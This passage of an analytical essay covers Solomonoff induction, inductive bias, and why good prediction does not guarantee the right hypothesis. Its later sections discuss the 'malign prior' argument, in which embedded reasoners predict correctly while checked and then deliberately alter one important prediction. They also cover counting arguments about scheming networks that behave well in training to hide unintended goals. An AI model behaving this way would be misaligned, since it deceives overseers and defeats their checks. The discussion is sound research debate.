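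Sterkenburg's objection doesn't make the measured bias any less useful. A bias can be adequate, in the sense defined earlier, whether the weight on accurate hypotheses comes from program length, compressibility or something else. If most of the data people care about are simple in a way that ordinary compression detects, networks can do well without resembling Solomonoff induction in any other way. Sterkenburg's question of which kinds of data suit this bias remains, and the seven-feature experiments can answer it only for small Boolean functions, where researchers can choose the target and compute its complexity in advance.

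## Why good predictions do not guarantee the right hypothesis

A learner with small regret predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class. But some arguments require the right hypothesis, one that matches the process of interest on all the cases that matter, including cases unlike anything in the data.

### Defining a person by a record of behaviour

One argument of this type is Christiano's 2012 proposal, which defines how a person decides by conditioning a universal prior on a record of what they perceived and did. The AI system's goal is whatever the person would conclude after centuries of reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, compares this with defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is an exact definition even though n is very hard to calculate.

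Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and he later described the part about modelling a person in a box as mostly superseded.

Another learner could also supply a precise definition. "The function that this network would compute after this training run on this record" is as definite as anything derived from the universal prior, and a computer could actually find it. But the record comes from ordinary life, while the definition concerns what someone would conclude after centuries of reflection. A learner could predict that person's emails almost perfectly and still be wrong about those conclusions. According to the blog post, a system that maximises a slightly wrong goal may act very differently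 from one that maximises the right goal.

In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano responds to a related worry, that minds are fragile and a slightly wrong simulation of a brain would soon go wrong. He thinks this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because wrong models make wrong predictions and observations then rule them out. This is a good answer for models that contradict the observations we have, but not for models that match them and fail only in situations we haven't observed.

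A learner can predict a record well and still miss the right hypothesis for at least four reasons. The hypothesis may be missing from the learner's class, it may have too little weight, the search may fail to find it, or a rival hypothesis may agree with it on all the data.

### The truth may be outside the class

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads three quarters of the time or one quarter of the time, and gives them equal weight. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, it would be ordinary to see 100 more heads than tails, which would make the odds 3^100 to 1, or about 5 × 10^47 to 1. The learner would then be practically certain of a false hypothesis. If tails later led by as much, it would be equally certain of the other one. The regret bound still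 holds, so the learner's total loss is at most one bit more than that of the better hypothesis.

This learner also predicts badly, which could alert someone to the problem. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017), Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen describe a less obvious failure. They gave a Bayesian learner a list of simple and complicated curves to fit to data. Every hypothesis assumed the same amount of noise at every point, but about half the points had no noise and lay at a single spot on the true curve, while the rest were scattered around the curve. The true curve was on the list, and only the assumption about noise was wrong. Yet as the data accumulated, the learner moved its weight to worse and worse curves with more and more parameters.

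The bad curves gained weight because they predicted well as a group. They passed close to the crowded spot and diverged elsewhere, so their averaged predictive distribution was narrow at that spot and wide everywhere else. This resembled the real pattern of noise better than any single hypothesis could, so the mixture had good log loss even though most of its weight was on poor curves. To fix this, Grünwald and van Ommen make the learner update more cautiously by raising the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power below one before multiplying it by the prior. They choose the power by checking how well individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict the next data point.

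A universal prior avoids this problem whenever a computable process generates the data, because its hypothesis class then includes the true pattern of noise. The problem can still arise when the process is incomputable. For example, a world in which somebody made decisions by exact Solomonoff induction would generally be incomputable, since no program can compute that person's predictions.

For a practical learner, the true hypothesis is almost certainly outside the class it considers. The bounds for time-limited programs only assume that some efficient program predicts well, which is enough for forecasting but not for defining a person. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which might be a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but the capacity to suffer may be part of what makes people care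 about each other. A class that only models people without bodies could predict what someone types and still exclude the person whose moral conclusions we wanted.

### Its weight may be too small

A learner may include the right hypothesis but give it so little weight that the available data can't make it dominant. A human brain has roughly 10^14 connections between nerve cells. If an accurate model of a person needs one bit for each connection, the regret bound against that model is 10^14 bits. Someone who types 10,000 characters a day for 50 years produces about 180 million characters, or 1.5 billion bits at eight bits per character. The bound is far larger than this entire record, so it guarantees nothing about how well the learner predicts it.

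The learner might still predict the record well with a rough model of English and of the person's habits that takes only a few million bits. By the earlier definition, the learner's bias would be adequate for predicting the typing, even if the right hypothesis had almost no weight.

One can object that a model of someone's decisions doesn't need every connection in the brain. Christiano makes a similar point, that the way a brain physically represents things makes little difference to predictions about the person. A richer record, such as one with brain scans, would also help. But it is unclear how much detail one can leave out before the model would reach different conclusions after a century of thought.

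Here unlimited computation may give the universal prior an advantage. Instead of listing the connections, a program can simulate the universe and pick out one person. Nobody knows how long the shortest such program is, but it might be much shorter than 10^14 bits. A practical learner couldn't use this shortcut because it can't simulate the universe. The shortcut may also defeat the purpose of the definition, as Christiano warned in 2011, because most of the program would describe the universe rather than the person.

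### The search may not find it

Solomonoff induction considers every program, but gradient descent may never reach a good hypothesis, even a simple one that would be easy to identify from the data.

The standard example is parity. Suppose each example has 30 yes-or-no features, and its label is "yes" if an odd number of the features on a secret list are present. There are 2^30 possible lists, or about a billion. A program that computes the label is very short, because it needs only 30 bits to state the list and a few instructions for counting. A small number of examples is enough to determine the list, because each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong lists. After 50 examples, the expected number of wrong lists remaining is 2^30/2^50, or about one millionth. A computer can find the right list almost instantly by treating each example as an equation and solving them together.

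Gradient descent has nothing to guide it towards the answer. A guess that differs from the secret list by one feature is right on exactly half of all inputs, and so is a guess that differs by 20. Getting closer to the secret list therefore doesn't reduce the error until the guess matches it exactly.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah analyse this problem in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). They prove that the gradient, averaged over all inputs, is almost the same whichever list is the secret one. Its variance across the possible lists is at most proportional to one divided by the number of lists. With 30 features, the gradient's information about the secret list is therefore tiny compared with the random variation between batches of examples. In their experiments, training took longer as the number of features grew, and at around 30 features the network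 still did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

The result has limits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) showed that ordinary networks do learn parity when it depends on only a few of the features, although the number of steps rises steeply as more features matter. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) showed that networks can learn it if the training data include the intermediate steps of the count. When some labels are wrong at random, solving equations fails too, and nobody knows an efficient replacement, so not every difficulty with parity is specific to gradient descent.

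In the parity problem, a large weight on the right hypothesis is not enough if the learner has to search for it. A Bayesian learner that gave half its weight to parity functions would find the secret list of features after a few dozen examples, while a network trained by gradient descent on the same examples might never find it. Defenders of practical learners can also say that real problems rarely resemble a secret list of features, much as Carnap said about laws involving prime numbers, and that may well be right for most prediction tasks.

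### A rival may agree with it so far

The last way to fail affects both the universal prior and practical learners. Suppose the right hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(−120) and a rival has a weight of 2^(−100). Both make definite predictions and agree on everything observed so far, and the data have ruled out all the other hypotheses.

| Stage | Odds for the rival | Mixture's total loss |
|---|---|---|
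| Before any data | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 0 bits |
| After the data rule out everything else | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 100 bits |
| After a trillion more cases on which the two agree | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 100 bits |
| After the first case on which they differ | 0 | 120 bits |

The regret bound allows the mixture to lose up to 120 bits more than the right hypothesis. The mixture loses the first 100 while narrowing the candidates to these two hypotheses, and then predicts perfectly for a trillion cases. It loses the remaining 20 on the first case where the two differ, because it gives the correct outcome a probability of about one in a million. Averaged over all the cases, the loss is about a ten-billionth of a bit per prediction. If the first case where the two differ is also the first important one, the mixture gets that case wrong despite its low average loss.

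Correcting the error can take longer if the hypotheses involve chance. Suppose that, in cases of a new type, the right hypothesis gives each of two outcomes a probability of 50 per cent, but the rival gives one of them 90 per cent. Each case then provides, on average, about 0.74 bits of evidence for the right hypothesis, so cancelling the rival's advantage of 20 bits takes about 27 cases. For most of them, the mixture predicts roughly as the rival does.

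Held-out data can't distinguish the right hypothesis from a rival unless they include a case where the two predict different things. Improving the learner's design doesn't necessarily help either, because it is reasonable, given the available evidence, to follow the hypothesis with more prior weight.

A rival that matches the right hypothesis except on Tuesday has to describe the exception, so it should usually be longer, although which hypothesis counts as longer depends on the machine, as with the emeralds. But a rival can also be shorter than the right hypothesis because it leaves something out. If the right hypothesis uses 20 bits to describe a part of the process that had no effect on the data, a rival without those 20 bits fits the data equally well. The missing part could still matter later, since someone's response to centuries of isolation could easily depend on features that played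 no part in their emails. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* concerns rivals that contain reasoning beings with their own reasons to alter the predictions, but a rival can make wrong predictions without containing any such beings.

### Separating preferences from errors

In some problems, rival hypotheses agree on all possible data, not just the data seen so far. One example is inferring what people want from what they do. People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends both on their preferences and on how well they pursue them. Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that favouring short descriptions doesn't separate the two.

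"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person by a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The paper also assumes that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation or better prediction could help the observer work out the reward function.

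Consider a man who smokes every evening and says that he wants to give up. Most people would conclude that he wants to stop but lacks the willpower. At least three other pairs fit everything he does:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else |
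| Follows a fixed rule listing his actual behaviour and ignores the reward | 0 for everything |

In the first pair he is perfectly rational and wants exactly what he gets, in the second he is perfectly perverse and dislikes everything he does, and in the third he has no preferences.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that each of these pairs is nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the man's behaviour. A short program can generate that behaviour by applying the simplest pair's planner to its reward function, and a few more instructions can turn the behaviour into any of the three pairs in the table. If these additions take at most c bits, each of the three is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair. In an ordinary programming language, c should be small. Someone could design a language that makes the correct pair very short, so Mindermann and Armstrong restrict their result to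 "reasonable" languages.

They also prove that reversing all the preferences attributed to a person makes the description of the behaviour only a few bits longer. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so do the opposite reward function and a planner that first reverses whatever reward function it receives. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the man wants to stop smoking or wants the opposite.

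They conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the three in the table. Describing a real person's biases would require specifying how strong each one is in each situation. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions, so a particular judgement contains information that the behaviour alone does not. If the conjecture is false, the correct pair may be as simple as the others, but a preference for simplicity still won't identify it.

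The practical consequences could be severe. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to an assistant that knows a person's behaviour but assumes nothing about the person's planner. Whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour and under which the assistant falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half the maximum possible amount.

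One objection is that people successfully work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. An observer could also look inside the brain instead of relying on behaviour, and might find separate mechanisms for wanting and planning. But the observer would still need some reason to call one mechanism the preferences and another a source of error.

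The theorem mostly does not affect Christiano's definition, because the definition depends on what the person would decide rather than what they want. A learner with the right model of the person's behaviour could simulate the centuries of reflection without separating preferences from mistakes. However, any mistakes the person makes during the reflection can end up in the goal.

### Testing whether a predictor has found the law

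The examples so far are mathematical, so they leave open how often trained networks predict well without the right hypothesis. Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' future positions accurately. Kepler had also described orbits accurately, but Newton found a law of force that applies to many other things.

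To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A network whose knowledge was organised around the law should learn this task from a small amount of data, but this one did poorly. The researchers also searched for a formula that matched its predicted forces. They found a physically meaningless formula instead of Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

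Networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. They tended to treat two different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. This is understandable, since the difference between the positions doesn't affect the next prediction, but it matters for other questions about the game.

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street maps implied by their directions contained impossible roads. Networks trained on efficient routes performed badly when forced to make detours. A network trained on random journeys, which cover many more situations, performed much better. This is what one would expect if random journeys rule out false maps that are consistent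 with the efficient routes.

These experiments are good evidence that a network can predict accurately without having learned the underlying law, but they don't show what caused the failure. The orbital network may have settled on a different hypothesis that fits orbits equally well, or its training may have failed to reach Newton's law. The network may also have contained something like the law that the extra training didn't use. The tests involved networks trained on one narrow type of data, so they are weak evidence of how often much larger models, trained on many types of data, fail in the same way.

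### What a guarantee would take

A learner can't avoid all these failures by predicting better on the data it already has, but it could ask for the answer when the hypotheses that remain plausible make different predictions. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda use this idea in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). Their learner imitates a demonstrator, who may be a person, by choosing actions on the demonstrator's behalf. It can also leave a decision to the demonstrator and learn from what the demonstrator does.

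At each step, the learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses about the demonstrator gives to that action. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator. Suppose there are two leading hypotheses and two actions. One hypothesis gives the actions probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and the other gives them 50 and 50. The learner then takes the first action with a probability of 50 per cent and the second with 30, and asks the demonstrator in the remaining 20 per cent of cases. It never asks if the hypotheses agree completely, and it always asks if each is certain of a different action.

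As long as the true hypothesis is among the leaders, the learner never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues use this to limit the probability of disasters. If an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it stays unlikely with the learner in charge. The learner also asks less and less often.

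To keep the true hypothesis among the leading candidates, one needs a lower bound on its prior weight. If that weight is at least w, the chance that the hypothesis's probability ever falls below a threshold α is at most α/w, because data that count heavily against a true hypothesis are rare. With w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the chance is at most 1 per cent. The learner can therefore be fairly safe by consulting every hypothesis whose current probability is at least α.

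In the earlier example, the right hypothesis had odds of a million to one against it. With a threshold of one in ten million, the learner would still consult it and ask for help on the first case where the two hypotheses made different predictions. It would avoid the 20-bit loss by asking one question.

The number of questions can be much higher. The rival's weight of 2^(−100) could instead be split among about a million rivals with a weight of 2^(−120) each, each wrong about a different case. The learner might then have to ask a million questions to eliminate them all. If rivals with that weight had a combined weight 2^100 times that of the truth, there could be more questions than a person could answer. Some of the questions would probably be about trivial disagreements, because the learner asks about every difference between its leading hypotheses, important or not.

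The guarantee also assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class and that someone can give a lower bound on its weight. Finding that bound is as hard as certifying a learner's bias. A very low threshold is safer, but it increases the number of hypotheses to consult and questions to answer.

Another problem is that a trained network gives only one hypothesis. Engineers can train several networks from different starting values and ask for help when they disagree. But if training samples functions roughly in proportion to their prior weight, and a rival has a million times the prior weight of the right hypothesis, training will nearly always produce the rival. The chance that even one of 1,000 networks has found the right hypothesis is then about 0.1 per cent. Nearly all the networks would agree on the rival, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they had found the right hypothesis.

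Finally, the method needs someone who can answer its questions. A demonstrator can say what to do in a situation that has just come up, if there is time to ask, but nobody can say what they would conclude after centuries of reflection. The method therefore can't check the part of Christiano's definition that most needs checking. In his later comments, Christiano preferred to use an imperfect model of a person only for an indirect goal such as "do whatever it is that people want". The model would then mainly have to support recommendations like "when the time comes, ask people", and ordinary behaviour provides far more evidence about those.

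## The argument that agents inside the universal prior would steer its predictions

In the examples so far, rival hypotheses made wrong predictions by accident. Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior also includes rival programs in which reasoning beings control the output and would deliberately make it wrong. The LessWrong forum's index page *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts about the argument, the latest from April 2025.

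### The premises

As Mark Xu expands it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the argument needs five claims:

1. Some short programs simulate worlds in which reasoning beings evolve.
2. A program's running time does not reduce its weight.
3. Some of these beings want to influence people who rely on a universal prior, and can work out how.
4. For some important records, a program that reaches the data through such beings is shorter than any program that reaches the data directly.
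5. Such a program keeps its weight as long as it predicts correctly, so the beings can wait for an important decision before they alter the predictions.

| Claim | Ingredients it uses |
|---|---|
| 1. Simulated beings | Breadth of hypotheses |
| 2. Free running time | Weights, unlimited computation |
| 3. Motive and ability | Unlimited computation, for the people who use the prior |
| 4. A shorter route | Weights |
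| 5. Waiting | Exact updating |

For the first claim, Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to simple rules. The shortest program for it that Xu cites contains about four bytes of information. Xu allows eight more bytes for a starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid and two for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals as the program's output. The total, rounded up, is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu's full range runs from 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate because nobody knows how many cells it takes to produce intelligent life, although ten are enough for a pattern that grows forever.

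Beings in a world with simple physics could infer that a short program simulates it. They would then look for the parts of their world that a short program is most likely to read out, and try to control those. In Xu's example, a program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could control that program's predictions by moving iron to or from the Moon. This would be pointless because the program is too long to have much weight, but beings elsewhere might be able to control programs with more weight.

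### Counting the bits

Suppose someone uses a universal prior to predict what a certain person will type. The shortest direct program might simulate our universe and pick out that person's typing. Xu adds that a program could instead simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

Those inhabitants don't know which record somebody will condition on, so they divide their output among many candidates. This reduces each candidate's weight, just as a longer program would. But they can ignore most candidates. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a universal machine on which the inhabitants' own world is simple, and that one in a thousand decisions made with the prior is important. Concentrating on worlds that use such a machine saves 20 to 30 bits, and concentrating on important decisions saves about 10.

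The table below uses Xu's 128 bits and the smaller saving for the machine. The other numbers are invented.

| Bits needed for | Direct program | Program with beings |
|---|---|---|
| The beings' world and its output | 0 | 128 |
| The laws and starting state of the user's world | 1,000 | 980 |
| Finding the data in that world | 500 | 40 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,148 |

The beings need far fewer bits to find the data because they only look for places where someone uses a universal prior to decide something important. The direct program has to specify where the record is, perhaps in terms of particles. With these numbers, the beings lead by 352 bits. If the direct program could find the data with 100 bits instead of 500, it would lead by 48 bits.

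In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth reduces the problem to much the same comparison, between the lengths of a description of the beings' physics and a pointer to one particular predictor. He cannot tell which is longer. He came to take the argument more seriously because Solomonoff induction does not assume that its data arrive at a computer. Under the prior, the data might come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, and a hypothesis needs extra bits to rule that out. A hypothesis about beings who care only about decision makers can leave out most of those bits.

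The answer may also depend on which universal machine is used. Lattimore and Hutter estimate each machine-dependent constant at 100 to 500 bits, which is about the size of the beings' lead in the table, so another reasonable machine could reverse the result.

Wei Dai has suggested that the beings could gain an advantage by running many simulations. In the version that Wyeth quotes, their world has the same laws as the user's world but a different starting state, and they run a trillion simulations of the user's world. Each simulation would have about the same weight as the original, so together they would far outweigh it. But singling out one simulation among a trillion should take about 40 more bits than if there were only one, which cancels the factor of a trillion. In the comments on his post, Wyeth denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies the weight by a trillion.

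### When the beings would act

Xu argues that a program needs no extra instructions to predict correctly for years and then switch to harmful predictions. The program contains the physics of a world, and the beings who evolve there decide to make the switch. Their intentions add nothing to the program's length, just as a program that simulates our universe needs no separate code for people's plans.

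The regret bound still limits the damage. If the direct program in the table is right, the mixture's total loss can't exceed 1,500 bits, so it can give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less at most 1,500 times. But the beings can choose which predictions to spoil, and a single prediction about which AI system to build might be enough for them. If nobody ever checks that prediction, they lose no weight for the false answer.

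Wyeth adds that if the beings intervene only at moments with short descriptions, they must do so less and less often, because there are few short descriptions. Out of about a billion moments (2^30), at most about one in a thousand can have a description shorter than 20 bits. Someone using the prior should therefore eventually learn that she is not in this kind of simulation. Wyeth doesn't think this settles the matter, because the number of bits needed to name a moment grows very slowly and the danger could last for many years.

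The beings might choose not to steer the predictions, because doing so would take computing power they could use for other purposes, and they might never observe the results. Xu answers that one large calculation might give them influence over many worlds, and that beings in a world rich in computing power could spare enough for it. Another objection is that different beings would want different things, so their efforts would cancel out. Xu thinks one simple world might dominate any particular version of the prior, since each extra bit of complexity halves a world's weight. These replies show that the beings might act, but don't make it likely, and Wyeth suspects that caring so much about other mathematical universes is a philosophical mistake.

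Some commenters on Wyeth's post think the victims could defend themselves by refusing to act on such influence, which would leave the beings no reason to attempt it. Others answer that people need beliefs in order to choose, and that a false prediction from the beings would look like any other belief to someone using the prior. Her world model might predict disaster from every option but one, and she could ignore this manipulation only if she recognised it.

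### Whether the beings can predict the user

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that the beings can't do what the third claim requires. They live inside a program, so they can calculate only what a program can calculate. No program can compute the universal prior's predictions, so the beings can't simulate a world in which someone uses the exact predictions. If the user's world doesn't permit such calculations either, the user must rely on a computable substitute, and the argument has not shown that beings who influence the universal prior can also influence the substitute.

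Suppose the substitute does run the program that contains the beings. To see what the user will do, the beings simulate the user's world, which runs the substitute, which runs a copy of the beings' own world. If each of these three layers spends a thousandth of its steps running the next, the beings' world must run for a billion steps to advance the copy by one. By the time their simulation reaches the moment when the substitute reads their output, that moment is far in their own past. They might guess the future instead of simulating it, but they would have to forecast another world's history over an enormous stretch of time.

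The other half of nostalgebraist's objection concerns the second claim. People will use a substitute for the universal prior only if it gives answers in reasonable time, so it has to ignore or penalise slow programs. A program that simulates a whole universe before producing any useful output is extremely slow. In nostalgebraist's summary, beings like us can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use our influence over it, and we have no influence over the faster predictors that we can reason about.

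How much this matters depends on the penalty. The variant of the speed prior described earlier gives a program that runs for t steps a penalty of only log₂ t bits, which is about 332 bits for 10^100 steps. The lead in the table was 352 bits, and a direct simulation of the user's universe would receive a similar penalty. A gradual penalty therefore might not remove the beings, but a fixed time limit would. So would the practical impossibility of running the program, whatever its theoretical weight.

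### Replies to the objection

One commenter on nostalgebraist's post compares the beings to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signals will win the government's trust, and where the other nine are weak, without building copies of the government and the other experts. In the same way, the beings might learn enough about a predictor to influence it without running it. This is a fair answer to the claim that influence requires a full simulation. But unlike the expert, who has dealt with governments before, the beings would have to work out the details of a foreign world from first principles.

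The same commenter defends reasoning about idealised models. Computer scientists learn a lot about real programs by studying the longest time they could take to run, and adjust the answer when a real case differs. The commenter thinks we can likewise assume that the beings approximate the universal prior well, see what follows, and correct the conclusion if practical predictors turn out to have a relevant property that the ideal lacks.

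Nostalgebraist answers that some idealisations fail however small the error they ignore. For example, a theory of air flowing past a wing seems nearly right if it leaves out friction, because air has very little, but it misses the thin layer next to the wing where friction determines much of the flow. The beings' problem may be similar. Their approximation of the prior contains approximations of other beings, who rely on still cruder approximations, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small at every level.

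In response, the commenter points to chess programs that choose moves by looking ahead and treat the later moves of both players as random. This is a crude model of an opponent who also looks ahead, but it works quite well. Another participant doubts that the beings could send a useful message even with an idealised device for handling the circularity. Such a device must give predictions that stay true after everyone has reacted to them, and in a game like rock-paper-scissors the only prediction that does so is that every move is equally likely. The commenter replies that other situations are more informative. If there are 2^100 possible actions and only two self-consistent outcomes, knowing which two they are conveys 99 bits. Both agree that settling the question would take a formal model, which neither has.

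The beings might also influence a fast predictor that doesn't simulate their world. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers people who use a universal prior to predict what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. A speed penalty may not protect them, because a short, fast program could reason abstractly about who might be simulating the situation and what they would want to output. That would answer the objection about running time, but the argument could no longer rely on simple physics to produce the beings without extra bits. The program's length would now include the bits needed to describe the reasoning itself.

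David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the original argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace it. One of Wyeth's commenters similarly argues that any fixed prior can be exploited if it assigns some inhabited worlds a probability that is a few orders of magnitude too high. If that is right, the incomputability of the universal prior matters less than nostalgebraist believes, though the beings still need a way to predict the person they hope to influence.

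### A version for practical learners

In 2020, Christiano offered a version of the argument that does not depend on simulated universes. It starts from the fact that the predictions of any two universal priors converge given enough data. With limited data, however, a hypothesis that reasons with a better prior can come to dominate the predictions of a poor one.

Drawing programs at random is a poor way to form expectations about the world. An intelligent agent that knew nothing about its surroundings could still do better by thinking. For example, it could set aside programs that don't explain why the agent exists and programs in which its choices make no difference. It could then divide the weight among far fewer programs.

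Suppose the learner's own prior gives the right hypothesis a weight w. Another program, r bits long, contains a reasoner whose prior gives the same hypothesis a weight v. The right hypothesis then enters the mixture in two ways, with weight w directly and with weight 2^(−r) × v through the reasoner. The indirect route has more weight if

log₂(v / w) > r,

that is, if the better prior saves more bits than it costs to describe the reasoner. With w = 2^(−1,000), v = 2^(−400) and r = 300, the indirect route has a weight of 2^(−700), which is 2^300 times that of the direct one.

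The reasoner reduces the bound on the mixture's regret from 1,000 bits to about 700, so the learner needs less data. But the learner also follows the reasoner's judgement on new questions, and while the reasoner and the direct hypothesis make the same predictions, more data won't raise the direct hypothesis's weight relative to the reasoner's.

Christiano worries that the reasoner may have goals of its own and predict well only as a means to them. It would predict well as long as someone was checking, and might stop when nobody could. A second worry applies even if the reasoner has no hidden plans. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains it with a network that has to answer questions whose answers people can't check. The network could answer honestly, or it could follow a simpler policy of giving whatever answer would look best to the people in charge. Training on questions that people can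 check rewards both policies equally, so it may produce the simpler one. Christiano is unsure how serious these problems are in practice, but considers them large obstacles in theory.

The error bounds don't exclude such a reasoner. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter argued in 2025 that induction over time-limited programs already behaves sensibly, because a regret bound still holds for it. Another replied that a reasoner with goals would predict very well on average, stay far below the bound, and choose when to make its few deliberate errors, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bounds rule such reasoners out. The second commenter is right about what the bounds guarantee, for the same reason that held-out data can't expose a rival that agrees with the truth on all of it. But the reply doesn't show that such a reasoner would have much weight.

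The first commenter's better point was that a general reasoner that runs some program is almost never the shortest way to implement that program, so the direct version should usually have more weight. By the formula, the reasoner has more weight only if its prior improves on the learner's by more than r bits. An improvement that large may not be possible for a simple process, though it might be for the whole of human behaviour. Nobody has measured either the improvement or r.

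### Learning a better prior

Christiano's remedy is to give the learner a better prior from the start, so that a reasoner inside it has nothing to improve on. His proposal, which he calls "learning the prior", relies on people's judgement about which hypotheses are plausible.

Imagine that we want to identify breeds of dog, and that we have labelled photographs taken outdoors but need answers for photographs taken indoors. Training a network on the outdoor pictures and hoping for the best would leave the result to the network's bias. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes the alternative. We search for a set of background notes, z, that people can read and use. The best notes are those with the highest value of

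log₂(probability people give to z) + log₂(probability people give to the correct labels, assuming z is true).

People then use these notes to label a random sample of the indoor photographs. A network learns to imitate those labels and applies them to the remaining indoor photographs. The network only has to generalize to photographs of the same kind as its training examples, because people have already handled the change from outdoors to indoors.

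Suppose one set of notes identifies huskies by their ears and another by the snow around them. People consider the notes about ears 250 times as plausible, an advantage of about 8 bits. On 500 outdoor photographs, the notes about snow predict the labels slightly better, by 5 bits in total. The notes about ears still lead by 3 bits, and they will work indoors. But if the notes about snow kept their advantage on another 500 photographs, they would lead by 2 bits, so a human prior can't compensate for biased data indefinitely. We would need notes that describe the snow as a coincidence.

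The harder problem is deciding what form the notes should take for difficult tasks. People could easily judge a few pages of text, but a learner limited to so little would perform far worse than a large network trained in the ordinary way. Christiano considered notes the size of a library, with a second network to summarise the relevant parts or debate their implications. People would then see only small pieces at a time, which might be enough to answer a particular question, but estimating the plausibility of the entire library from a few extracts is much harder.

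About a year later, Christiano wrote that he had moved away from this idea and that the notes would probably have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, suggested in 2022 that the notes would probably end up being the network's weights. Beth Barnes, who worked on the proposal, has said that no version yet looks as if it would work, though she considered the direction promising. She also compares the proposal with attempts to extract human-understandable knowledge from a trained network. If the notes have to be weights, the two projects face much the same difficulty, because people can't judge how plausible a billion numbers are until they know what the numbers mean.

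### Counting hypotheses in neural networks

A related dispute is about whether training would produce a network with hidden goals at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a counting argument that it would in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A network with almost any long-term goal might behave well in order to get through training, while only a few goals are ones its designers intended. If training selects among networks that behave well, it should therefore usually select one with an unintended goal.

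Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks couldn't generalise at all, since most functions that fit the training data are wrong about everything else. In the seven-feature experiments, for example, training found good functions for simple targets even though useless ones were far more numerous. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network would have a separate component that could hold any goal.

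Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made a counting argument of his own, replied that they should have counted programs or parameter settings instead of functions. Bushnaq's learner shows why this changes the answer. Its strings are equally weighted, so a count of them correctly predicts that the learner will favor simple functions.

Hubinger's correction answers the comparison with generalisation, but it also makes his conclusion depend on the lengths of the programs as well as the number of possible goals. Suppose there are a million unintended goals, and that a program with any one of them is 30 bits longer than a program with the intended goal. Together, the unintended programs have about a thousandth of the intended program's weight. If each is only 10 bits longer, they have about a thousand times its weight. Nobody knows the actual description lengths, which was also true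 for the beings in the universal prior. For a network, the conclusion also depends on whether parameter space favours short programs of this kind, which Bushnaq could not prove, and on whether gradient descent finds them.

Measurements by Mingard and colleagues support the idea that training often follows the prior, but their networks were far too small or too narrowly trained to contain a reasoner with goals. Belrose and Pope are therefore right that counting alone provides no evidence for networks that do. Such networks may still be probable, but someone who expects them needs a reason to think their descriptions are short.

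### The premises under a practical learner

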